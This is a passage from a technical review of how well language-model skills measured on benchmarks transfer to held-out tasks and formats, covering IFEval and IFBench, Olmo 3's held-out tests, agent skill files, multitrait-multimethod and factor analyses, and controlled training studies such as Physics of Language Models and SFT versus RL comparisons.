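| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0% | 39.4% |
| Tülu 2 training on Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7% | 13.6% |

With the first prompt, the Tülu 2 model scored highest of the twelve, half a point above Qwen, but with the second it was 41 points behind. The new prompt changed several things at once, so the comparison can't show whether Qwen had mainly lacked room to reason or had misunderstood the notation. But someone who had tried only the first prompt would have concluded that none of these models could solve a quarter of the problems.

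The prompt mattered much less on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Qwen scored 56.2% with the prompt from the Llama 3.1 evaluations and 54.2% with the new one. This may be partly because models answer with a letter, so the scorer is less likely to reject a correct answer for how it is written.

### New constraints for instruction following

IFEval tests whether a model obeys requests that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. It has 25 types of constraint. Lambert and colleagues wrote IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution"), which has a very similar structure but 52 new types of constraint, such as making each word of a reply start with the next letter of the alphabet. Their finished 8B model scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on IFEval-OOD. Other models had similar gaps, and Lambert and colleagues concluded that models generally overfit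 to IFEval.

The gap alone does not establish this, because following the alphabet is harder than counting sentences. Performance also rose during training by 0.56 logits on IFEval and 0.41 on the new constraints, which suggests that much of the improvement transferred.

An experiment with the training data gives much better evidence of overfitting. Lambert and colleagues repeated the first stage without their "persona" data, which are synthetic examples for instruction following, mathematics and code. The IFEval score fell from 72.8% to 53.6%, but the score on the new constraints barely changed, from 17.6% to 18.0%. The difficulty of the new constraints cannot explain this difference. If adding the data had raised both scores by the same amount in logits, the score on the new constraints would have risen from 18% to about 34%.

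Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, turned the idea into a public benchmark, IFBench, with 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues also blame overfitting, but they chose challenging constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, so here too the low scores may partly reflect the difficulty of the constraints.

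They also trained two copies of an intermediate version of Tülu 3 8B on the same prompts, one by reinforcement learning and the other on pairs of better and worse answers. The constraints in these prompts included the types used in IFEval. The reinforcement learning copy scored 89.7% on IFEval, ten points above the other copy, but led by only 1.3 points on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%). A developer who looked only at IFEval would have greatly overestimated the advantage of reinforcement learning for new constraints.

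Variety in training helped more. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 further constraints for training, none of which appears in IFBench, and combined several in each prompt. Their best recipe raised the same model from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. A familiar constraint can also include values the model hasn't seen in training. Models trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences, for example, did consistently worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked about as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better.

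Some transfer to new types of constraint also occurs without such variety. In *VerIF* (2025), reinforcement learning on only five types of constraint clearly improved performance on most of the types in IFEval, including some absent from training. The gains were larger for the types covered in training.

A held-out benchmark can miss a problem if it shares a weakness with the benchmark it checks. Programs score both IFEval and IFBench by checking only whether a reply meets the constraint, so neither benchmark can detect a drop in the general quality of replies. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' trained models answered a maths problem about a flower shop by repeating the required keywords in bold. Their best Tülu model also fell from 33.5% to 21.3% on AlpacaEval, which compares the general quality of replies.

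### Olmo 3 and its held-out tests

The Allen Institute kept the practice for its later models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) calls on all developers to keep some benchmarks unseen and say which ones, since outsiders cannot otherwise know what a score means. *Olmo 3* (2025) names four unseen benchmarks for its base models: MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Mathematics, LBPP (coding) and BIG-Bench Hard. The developers did not run them on Olmo 3 before its release. The table compares scores on two of them with the average score on the development benchmarks for the same skill.

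| Model | Mathematics, development | DeepMind Mathematics | Coding, development | LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 53.9 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 61.9 | 29.6 | 39.7 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.0 | 40.3 | 36.3 | 11.8 |
| K2-V2 70B | 72.9 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 19.9 |

Olmo 3 improved on OLMo 2 in all four columns, so its gains extended beyond the benchmarks that guided its development. In mathematics, Olmo 3 matched Llama on the development benchmarks but trailed it by 11 points on the held-out one. K2-V2 led Olmo 3 by 11 points on the development benchmarks but by almost nothing on the held-out one. However, these tests were held out only for Olmo 3, and outsiders cannot tell whether the other models' developers used them.

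A benchmark can be held out from some development decisions and used for others. Developers used BIG-Bench Hard to guide work on Tülu 3, held it out for the Olmo 3 base models, and included it in the regular suite for Olmo 3's later training stages. IFBench has also moved from being held out to the regular suite. Olmo 3's 32B reasoning model scored 83.9% on IFEval and 37.0% on IFBench after its first stage of tuning, and a later version, Olmo 3.1, reached 93.8% and 68.1%. The gain on IFBench is impressive, but because the benchmark was by then in the regular suite, it is weaker evidence of how the model handles constraints that the developers had never looked at.

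Held-out tests can also overlap with development tests. To measure how well models handle long documents, the Olmo 3 developers used one benchmark, RULER, during development and held out another, HELMET. They acknowledge that the two share some material, mostly easy parts on which models score near the maximum. With documents of about 65,000 tokens, Olmo 3 32B trailed Mistral Small 3.1 by nine points on RULER and by 0.2 points on HELMET. A large difference on a development benchmark may therefore not reappear on a held-out one.

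For the development suite, the team first grouped benchmarks by how similarly they ranked 70 outside models, treating benchmarks with correlated results as tests of the same skill. They then moved some benchmarks by hand so that each group had a single format. Keeping formats apart made sense because format can change scores substantially. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, Gemma 3 27B scored 12.4% when it had to write the answer and 95.8% on a multiple-choice version. Olmo 3 32B scored 74.1% on the written version and 96.4% on the multiple-choice one. Gemma could evidently find the right answer among options, so its low written score is a poor measure of how well it reads.

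### Agents that learn from practice tasks

By 2026 researchers were asking the same question about agents, models that use tools over many steps. Some agents practise on training tasks, record what worked in a file of instructions, and load that file before new tasks. The researchers call this file a "skill", which is different from a latent skill.

*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested six methods of writing these files on six benchmarks, using the same model throughout. Of the 36 final files, 21 improved performance on the training tasks. Five of those 21 kept the whole gain on new tasks of the same type, thirteen kept part of it, and three kept none.

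They also ran the agent with no file to account for unequal difficulty between the training and test tasks. On spreadsheet tasks, every method scored 17.5 to 30 points lower on the test tasks than on the training tasks, but the agent without a file also dropped by 15 points, so much of the fall came from harder tasks. Their measure, retention, is a file's gain over no file on the test tasks minus its gain on the training tasks. For example, an agent might score 60% on the training tasks and 45% on the test tasks without a file, and 80% and 57% with one. The raw drop with the file is 23 points, but the gains are 20 points in training and 12 on the test, so retention is −8 points.

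The files that transferred badly often applied a fix for one task to all tasks. One file originally included an instruction to create a summary file when the task required it. A later edit changed this to always creating one, which raised the training score by 5 points and lowered the test score by 5.

The counts are uncertain because each test had between 17 and 40 tasks, so a single task could move a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points. Piao and colleagues also selected files that had done well in training. Some of those files had probably done well by chance, so we would expect gains to shrink on new tasks even if the files contained no bad rules.

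*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds the relation between training and test tasks into its design. Each group of tasks shares one simulated business, with rules a model could not know in advance, such as which sponsors get priority and which customers are blacklisted. A group has five training tasks, which each reveal some of the rules, and five test tasks, which combine the rules in new ways. For example, a test task may need the priority rule and the blacklist rule together when no training task did. Because the training and test tasks share rules, there is reason to expect transfer between them before seeing any scores.

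Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the best result across 240 tasks, scoring 50.6% without practice and 67.1% after studying the training tasks with their answers. A model given all the hidden rules scored 91.6%, so the rules were usable and most of the shortfall came from failing to learn or apply them.

The size of the gains partly reflects how GDPevo selected tasks. It kept only groups on which a trial agent scored about 40–60% without practice, gained 10 to 30 points with practice, and still finished below 80%. The instruction files also recorded how to use the simulated systems and how to lay out answers, so some of the gain probably came from familiarity with the tasks. A small experiment with three groups fits this explanation. Files that agents wrote with access to the answers helped most within their own group and lowered the score in five of six transfers to another business area. When agents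 saw only their scores while writing the files, three of the six transfers raised the score, and the worst lowered it by one point.

Schröder (2026), in *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments*, tested a model on new tasks from the generator that produced its training material and on an independent examination. The 4-billion-parameter model learned to edit files in Vim, a text editor that takes typed commands. A larger model wrote practice tasks from the manual and supplied most of the solutions, and Schröder trained on solutions that worked when run. One version of this training raised the success rate from 11.2% to 62.5% on new tasks from the generator, and from zero to 1.8% on 100 examination tasks written by people. Training on fewer but harder practice tasks achieved 3.5% on the examination.

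Schröder also trained a control model on the same solutions, paired with the wrong requests. If familiarity with the tool were enough, this model should have passed some examination tasks, but it passed none in 1,200 attempts. But it also did far worse than the untrained model on tasks from the generator, with 9 successes against 133. It had probably learned to ignore requests, which could have hidden any benefit from familiarity.

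The examination was so hard that the untrained model never passed a task, which makes transfer look smaller than it was. On 228 easier exercises, also written by people, a copy of the model trained on the harder practice tasks succeeded in 41% of attempts, compared with 15% for the untrained model.

Later rounds of training produced smaller gains, of 1 to 6 points on tasks from the generator, and no clear gain on the examination. Schröder calculates that if transfer had continued at the earlier rate, the examination score would have risen by only 0.1 to 1.3 points. With 100 tasks, the examination could reliably detect only rises of 2.8 points or more, and detecting even the largest predicted gain would have required at least 720 tasks. The results were visibly noisy, with one trained model passing 25 of 400 attempts in one run of the examination and 30 of 400 in another.

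## Comparing scores across many models and benchmarks

A held-out benchmark tests transfer only if it requires the same skill as the benchmark it checks. Researchers can look for a shared skill by correlating the two benchmarks' scores across many models, but the scores may also correlate because the benchmarks share a format or because some models are better at nearly everything.

### Skills crossed with formats

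Psychologists had this problem with tests of personality and ability. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several traits by several methods and tabulating the correlation between every pair of tests. For language models, the traits are skills and the methods can be task formats. The matrix helps separate skill from method variance, the variation in scores that comes from how a trait is measured.

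Suppose many models take tests of chemistry and arithmetic, each in a multiple-choice and an open version. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. These figures are invented:

| | Chemistry, multiple choice | Arithmetic, multiple choice | Chemistry, open | Arithmetic, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, multiple choice | (0.80) | | | |
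| Arithmetic, multiple choice | 0.40 | (0.80) | | |
| Chemistry, open | 0.70 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| Arithmetic, open | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent a test's scores are when it is repeated. They should be the highest in the table. If the tests measure skills, the correlations between two formats of one skill (0.70) should also be high (convergent validity). They should be higher than the correlations between different skills, whether those share a format (0.40) or not (0.30) (discriminant validity). If the tests mainly measured formats, the 0.70s and 0.40s would swap places. Models' scores in multiple-choice chemistry would then correlate more strongly with their scores in multiple-choice arithmetic than with their scores in open-question chemistry.

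I̶n this example, general ability accounts for 30% of the variance in each test, the specific skill for 40%, the format for 10% and noise for 20%. If these sources are independent, the correlation between two different tests is the sum of the shares they have in common:

*r* = 0.30 + 0.40 (if they share a skill) + 0.10 (if they share a format).

Even tests with neither in common correlate at 0.30, so a positive correlation alone is poor evidence of a shared skill. If all the models had the same general ability, the three correlations would be 0.57, 0.14 and 0.

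This only works if each skill is tested in each format. If every chemistry test were multiple choice and every arithmetic test were open-ended, any two chemistry tests would share both a skill and a format, and nobody could tell which one made their scores agree.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a matrix for language models whose methods include paraphrasing and translating the prompt. The matrix is limited to matters such as political position and excludes arithmetic, formal logic and code. Matched items like those of Liu and colleagues could fill a matrix for skills if evaluators ran them on many models and split the questions by subject.

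### Fifty-six benchmarks and their labels

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the matrix to existing benchmarks, which do not form such a neat design. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks (17 of capabilities and 39 of safety) without worked examples in the prompt.

The researchers took a short phrase from each benchmark's original paper about what it was meant to measure, and grouped similar phrases under one "assigned concept". For benchmarks from HELM, a large earlier evaluation project, they used HELM's category if it had one. This produced eleven concepts, including reasoning, knowledge, refusal (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones). Some are very broad; "reasoning" covers school mathematics, law-school admission puzzles and filling in missing entries in a database.

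Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four more because of format problems. One of these, bAbI, had instructions to answer in a single word, but the correct answers to 52 of its 1,000 questions had two words, such as "west north". 47 of the models scored zero on those questions. The screening therefore removed some clear format effects before the main analysis.

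For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated how similarly the two ranked the models. If the concepts were distinct, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than a reasoning benchmark agrees with a knowledge benchmark. Summarisation was distinct in this way, but among the other capability benchmarks, pairs with the same concept agreed no more, on average, than pairs with different concepts. General ability cannot fully explain this, because it should raise both averages equally unless some benchmarks depend on it more than others.

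Safety benchmarks for the same concept agreed much less, by 0.29 on average. Desai and colleagues do not take this as a sign that the benchmarks are badly constructed, since a concept like bias may have several parts that need not be correlated.

They then looked at answers to individual questions on the 37 benchmarks where each answer was either right or wrong. They used the earlier logit formula without its terms for format and familiarity, leaving only a model's ability and a question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability per model for each benchmark. The table shows how much the separate abilities improved the predictions, on the same scale as for the demand ratings, where chance is 0.5.

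| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

A single ability predicted answers to a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark about as well as it predicted answers to two reasoning benchmarks. Only refusal and over-refusal clearly needed two abilities. Even that result may overstate how different they are, because the single-ability version only allows for a trait that raises both scores. A general tendency to refuse would raise one score and lower the other, and the rankings on the two concepts were negatively correlated, with an average of −0.42.

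Correlations can also show that scores on a benchmark depend on something other than what it is meant to measure. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a passage about Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, followed by the question "Who is strong?" The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on the other bias benchmarks. This matters because developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

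### Shared format against shared concept

Desai and colleagues compared the effects of format and concept across the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They sorted these benchmarks into three scoring formats: multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key, and free answers that a language model judged. They then predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept, so format was the better predictor.

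Distinguishing only between benchmarks judged by a language model and all others raised the coefficient for format to 0.526 and lowered the one for concept to −0.058. The gap appeared in both older and newer models. It barely changed when a different judge re-scored four of the benchmarks, so it does not seem to be specific to one judge.

However, the formats were not fully crossed with the concepts. All the judged benchmarks in this comparison tested refusal, and only one refusal benchmark, SGBench-mcq, used another format. The possible pairs under the two-way coding include:

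| Pair | Same concept? | Same format? |
|---|---|---|
| Two judged refusal benchmarks | Yes | Yes |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning and comprehension | No | Yes |
| SGBench-mcq and reasoning | No | Yes |
| SGBench-mcq and judged refusal | Yes | No |
| Judged refusal and reasoning | No | No |

Concept and format can be told apart only in pairs where the two columns differ. Most of these pairs either involve a single benchmark, SGBench-mcq, or combine reasoning with comprehension. General ability would make reasoning and comprehension scores correlate regardless of format. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor, and suggest that future work subtract it from each benchmark. Without that correction, the coefficient of 0.526 may largely reflect the difference between declining harmful requests and solving problems.

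SGBench-mcq ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like judged refusal benchmarks. Its rankings correlated at about 0.5 with those of two reasoning benchmarks. But when SGBench-mcq was paired with each of these two, assuming separate abilities predicted individual answers better than assuming a shared one, with gains of 0.030 and 0.035. Similar rankings therefore did not mean that the questions drew on one ability.

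A comparison within the bias benchmarks comes closer to a crossed design, because several of them measure both gender and racial bias. The correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was, on average, 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. This is good evidence that the design of a benchmark matters, but design includes more than format. For example, BBQ asks about ambiguous situations, while DecodingTrust-Fair has models predict people's incomes and compares the predictions across groups. These two benchmarks may measure different kinds of bias.

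### Finding skills by factor analysis

Desai and colleagues started from labels and checked them against the scores. Factor analysis works the other way round, from the scores to the skills. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives the basic model as

*x* = *Lf* + *e*.

Here *x* is a model's list of scores, *f* is its positions on a few unobserved factors, and *e* is the part of each score specific to that test. The loadings in *L* measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. If the scores are standardised and the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor.

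Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks and settled on eight factors. XSum, in which models summarise news stories in one sentence, had a loading of 0.86 on a factor they call document reading. SQuAD, in which models answer questions about a passage, had a loading of 0.85. That factor alone implies a correlation of 0.86 × 0.85, or 0.73, between scores on the two tasks.

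Many different sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well. Maimon and colleagues chose the set in which each factor depended strongly on a few tasks and weakly on the rest. They then used language models to generate possible names for the factors. The structure was fairly stable, and all eight factors reappeared when the researchers removed a random 30% of the evaluated models. But they do not claim that eight is the only correct number of factors.

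Some tasks with different formats loaded on the same factor. A factor for specialised knowledge included yes/no questions about short passages (BoolQ, 0.84), multiple-choice medical questions (MedQA, 0.80) and mathematics problems with written answers (GSM8K, 0.46). But judging whether two sentences mean the same thing loaded on a different factor from judging whether a sentence answers a question, although both tasks require a yes-or-no judgement about a pair of sentences.

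Maimon and colleagues also point out that SQuALITY, in which models summarise long documents, and Math loaded on the same factor, at 0.78 and 0.49 respectively. They think both tasks demand exactness. This is a weaker example of transfer across formats, because both tasks require written answers and the same language model judged them.

They conclude that the factors follow what tasks demand and not surface features such as format. Their appendix makes this less clear-cut, because the main tasks on most factors share an output format. Three factors consist mostly of classification tasks, three consist mostly of tasks with written answers, and only two mix the formats.

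A factor's name can also mislead. The factor that Maimon and colleagues call fine-grained entailment and bias gave its highest scores to Falcon-7B-Instruct and Koala, which are small, early chat models. Across 13 models, scores on it correlated at −0.81 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. Maimon and colleagues suggest that people dislike the cautious, rigid answers that go with this skill. The factor may instead partly reflect how well models keep to the required answer format, since the study kept models that gave valid answers to as few as half of the examples used to check the prompts.

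### How both results can hold

The finding that tasks of different form share a factor is compatible with the finding that format predicts similarity better than concept, because general ability, a shared skill and a shared format can all contribute to a correlation. Scores on two particular tasks can correlate because of a shared skill even if tasks with a shared format correlate more on average. The appendix of Maimon and colleagues fits this, as most of their factors follow format.

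Neither study supports grouping benchmarks by their usual categories. Desai and colleagues found that the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" did little to separate capability benchmarks, and Maimon and colleagues found that tests of textual entailment (whether one text follows from another) did not all fall under the same factor.

The first study used language models to judge only refusal and over-refusal. The second used one to judge summaries, trivia, mathematics and other tasks, and these spread over several factors, so a shared judge is not enough to make benchmarks behave alike. This is another reason to think that the large coefficient for judged benchmarks is due in large part to their common subject.

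The number of factors also depends on the method and the sample. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 5,000 models in which one factor explained 79% of the variance across six benchmarks. A single factor also dominates after researchers train every model on each benchmark, as a later section explains. The method Maimon and colleagues used to choose their loadings tends to spread such a general factor over several narrower ones. Sakhawat and colleagues cite a further problem, that simple factor models tend to track model size rather than specific capabilities.

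### Predicting performance on new benchmarks

If the skills that researchers infer from scores are real and general, they should predict how models do on benchmarks that weren't used to estimate them. Arda and colleagues tested this with a system called SkillEval, using 3,811 models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks: MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, IFEval and MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning about a story.

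A language model listed the skills that each question needed, and a program merged the resulting 13,276 labels into 100 skills. Three people checked a sample of 780 skill-question pairs, and the majority accepted 84%. A neural network then estimated each model's mastery of each skill from that model's right and wrong answers, and estimated a new question's difficulty from its text. On new questions from the same five benchmarks, the network's predictions scored 0.72, where chance is 0.5.

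For the transfer test, the network was trained without MuSR and IFEval. On the 1,292 questions from the two benchmarks, its score fell to 0.469, no better than chance. That score may exaggerate the failure, because pooling the benchmarks also penalises the network for misjudging which is harder.

Arda and colleagues therefore also looked at each benchmark separately. For each question, they picked the model to which the network assigned the highest probability of success and checked whether that model's answer was right.

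| Way of choosing the model | Correct on MuSR | Correct on IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 41.5% | 43.7% |
| Always the model that did best in training | 46.7% | 73.1% |
| By predicted success on each question | 47.0% | 41.0% |

They describe transfer to MuSR as successful and attribute it to the skills MuSR shares with BIG-Bench Hard. But the advantage over always using the strongest model was only about two questions out of 756. Knowing which model was best overall would have worked almost as well, so this is weak evidence that the specific skills transferred.

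On IFEval, the network's choices were worse than random. Part of the reason is that the network had no basis for estimating 15 of the 100 skills, which had no training questions once both benchmarks were left out. Fourteen of these skills occur in IFEval, but only 23% of its questions involve one. If the network had failed all of those questions and matched the strongest model's average on the rest, it would still have been right about 56% of the time, so it must also have chosen badly on questions whose skills it had seen in training.

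The test cannot show whether format caused this, because IFEval differs from the training benchmarks in its questions, how models respond and how a program scores the responses. Many of the skills are also tied to one benchmark. For example, 414 of the 418 questions assigned to "word count constraints" come from IFEval.

Another check suggests that the skill estimates contain little beyond performance on particular kinds of task. After Arda and colleagues accounted for each model's overall accuracy, the estimates still had a correlation of 0.35 with accuracy on new questions for the same skill. The correlation fell to 0.135 after accounting for accuracy on each benchmark, and to 0.021 after accounting for accuracy on each of 38 subtasks. The questions in a subtask tend to share a format and a topic, so the estimates may reflect performance on either.

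### Populations and single models

Correlations describe differences between models, so they can miss a problem that all models share. Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% on multiple-choice questions, and 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% on open versions. The correlation is 1, although every model loses 30 points. A low correlation can also mislead, because noise will largely determine the order of models that are almost equally good, even if both tests need the same skill.

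A factor also does not have to correspond to anything inside a model. Developers with more money may train their models on more mathematics and more law. Scores in the two subjects would then rise together across models, even if each model handled the subjects in separate ways.

For a single model, a correlation gives only a rough idea of what score to expect. If scores on the second test have a standard deviation *σ*, the typical error in predicting them from the first is

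*σ*√(1 − *r*²).

With a correlation of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical prediction error is about 11 points, so a model that scores 10 points below the prediction is not unusual. A shortfall of 30 points would be worth investigating, but its size would not show its cause.

In the screening by Desai and colleagues, for example, the results on Dyck, a test of matching brackets, ranked the three models shared with HELM differently from HELM's results. The disagreement showed that something was wrong, but they had to read the outputs to find out what. They found that Llama-2-70B had not produced a single answer that the program could score.

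## Training models on known formats and looking inside them

Correlations across models do not explain why a particular model fails in a particular format. To find out, researchers can train a model on data whose formats they know. They can also train two copies that differ in one respect, so that a difference in scores has a known cause. The drawback is that these models are usually small and their training data artificial. Researchers can also look inside a network to see whether it handles a fact or skill the same way when the format changes.

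### Facts a model can recite but not report

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a model that has read a fact in one form can give it in another. They invented 100,000 people and generated a six-sentence biography of each, covering birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small language models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested the models on the same questions about the other half. Because the people were invented, the models could have learned those answers only from the biographies.

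After tuning, the models answered questions about the first half almost perfectly, which largely rules out unfamiliarity with the questions as an explanation for failure. They could also reproduce the facts in everyone's biography when given the preceding text. Yet a model trained on one biography per person correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half. Changing the training text solved the problem, but larger models, more passes through the data and different tuning settings did not.

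| Training text | Correct answers about the second half |
|---|---|
| One biography per person | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |
| One biography per person, with the questions about the first half mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

The model trained on single biographies did best on birth dates, with 33% correct. The birth date always came straight after the name, so Allen-Zhu and Li suspected that the model had tied each later fact to the preceding text rather than to the person. They checked this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's internal state. A probe could identify the person's employer only about 2% of the time early in a biography, but 100% of the time just before the employer's name appeared. In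 the model trained on five shuffled wordings, probes could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had mentioned any of them.

A model can therefore store a fact, understand the question and still be unable to answer. In this case the model had learned the narrow skill of continuing a familiar biography. Training on varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one, so a model may not need to see a fact in many wordings if it has seen other facts in varied forms.

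The models were small and the data artificial, but the design isolates recall well because only one of the six facts can be inferred from another (the employer determines the place of work). *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the biographies so that no fact can be inferred from the others, and cites evidence that small models trained on such biographies store and use facts much as large models do.

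### Letter puzzles with altered prompts

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used controlled training to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The problems apply two operations in turn to a string of letters. One moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA.

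The models solved every problem of the kinds they had trained on but failed on closely related kinds. A model trained on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested on the fourth wrote correct intermediate steps but got only 0.01% of the final answers right. A model trained on strings of four letters solved no problems with strings of three or five letters.

To test format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the prompt. Performance fell as they changed more of the prompt, and insertions lowered it the most. Changing the letters or the names of the operations had a larger effect than changing the surrounding words, which are closer to pure format. Deleting a letter from the string creates a different problem, which means much of the drop is not a format effect in the sense used here.

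Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly a model can do on new data. With high probability,

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks with more training data.

*B* is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures how different the training and test data are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If a format never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*. Since the error can never exceed *B* anyway, the theorem is consistent with anything from perfect transfer to total failure. The evidence that reasoning breaks down in new formats therefore comes from the experiments.

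The models were tiny, some with only 62,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the results may not hold for larger ones. Zhao and colleagues also trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and tuned two existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the letter problems. All showed similar trends, which partly answers this concern.

The narrow training data is a bigger concern. If a model has learned a task only from four-letter strings, nothing in its training teaches it to handle five-letter ones, whereas commercial models have seen most common tasks in many forms. The failures were also easy to repair. When Zhao and colleagues tuned a model on data in which about 15 of every 100,000 examples used a previously unseen combination of operations, it quickly learned to handle that combination.

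### New rules for a card game

The training method may matter as much as the training data. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it produces its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. Both methods started from the same model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that had already had some SFT, and used equal amounts of computation.

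In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. For example, with a 2, a 4, a 6 and a king, the old solution 10 + 6 + 4 × 2 no longer works, but 13 × 2 − 6 + 4 does. In the second task, the model had to follow a route through a city, using compass directions ("northeast") in training and relative ones ("slightly left") in the test. In a third test, the model saw pictures of the cards, with black suits in training and red suits in the test.

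| Test | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation in text, relative directions (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Card game in pictures, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |

The navigation test changes little besides the response format, though relative directions also depend on which way the traveller is facing. A score of 1.3% is lower than we would expect from picking turns at random. The model was probably still answering with compass directions, which would mean that SFT had made it keep to the trained response format but had not necessarily damaged its ability to navigate.

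The other two results need more caution. RL raised the score on the new card values by only 3.5 points, and the gain depended on how many attempts the model had with feedback from a checking program. The gain was about 6 points with ten attempts and half a point with one. On the picture version, SFT did much worse than RL even under the trained conditions, so its low score with red suits may reflect poor learning as well as poor transfer. RL also failed entirely on a base model that could not follow the required format, and it could not restore performance on new rules after excessive SFT.

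Later work attributes much of the difference to the training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT models trained on a fixed prompt kept applying the old meaning of the instructions. Varying the prompts during training made them perform well on unseen versions of the instructions. Adding worked reasoning also helped on harder problems, and the two together matched or beat RL in the paper's tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning.

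The amount of data also matters. During RL, a model generates many attempts at each problem, so it may learn from far more solutions than an SFT model sees. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched the total number of attempts behind each method and found that SFT generalised as well as RL. With a better mix of sources for the example answers, SFT generalised better than RL. The claim that RL generalises while SFT memorises therefore seems too strong. Chu and colleagues showed that SFT on uniform prompts can tie a skill to one format, but not that SFT must do so.

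### One fact in six formats

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tracked individual facts through the training of an open model, Olmo 3 7B. They did not control its training data, but they tested 105 checkpoints that its developers had saved during training. The 230 facts covered capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. They tested each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format.

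If a model keeps one store of facts that every format draws on, a fact it can retrieve in one format should be available in any other format it has mastered. Elhelo and colleagues express this as

*E*(fact, format) ≤ max(*E*(fact, any other format), *E*(format)).

Each *E* is a point in training. *E*(fact, format) is when the model first retrieves the fact reliably in that format, and *E*(format) is when it first does so for at least a quarter of all the facts. If a model can complete "The capital city of France is" from step 80,000 and becomes competent at open questions at step 85,000, it should be able to answer the open question about France's capital by then.

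They counted a fact as reliably retrieved when the average probability of the first token of the correct answer, adjusted for chance, exceeded 0.6. They left out cases that could not test the prediction, such as the format in which a fact first appeared. In 47.9% of the remaining 1,031 cases, the fact did not appear in the new format by the expected point, compared with 50.3% for the larger Olmo 3.1 32B. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, the figures were 50.9% and 49.2% for the smaller model, and 44.7% and 33.5% for the larger one.

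| Format | Model competent from | Facts that appeared in time |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a sentence | Step 70,000 | 31.9% |
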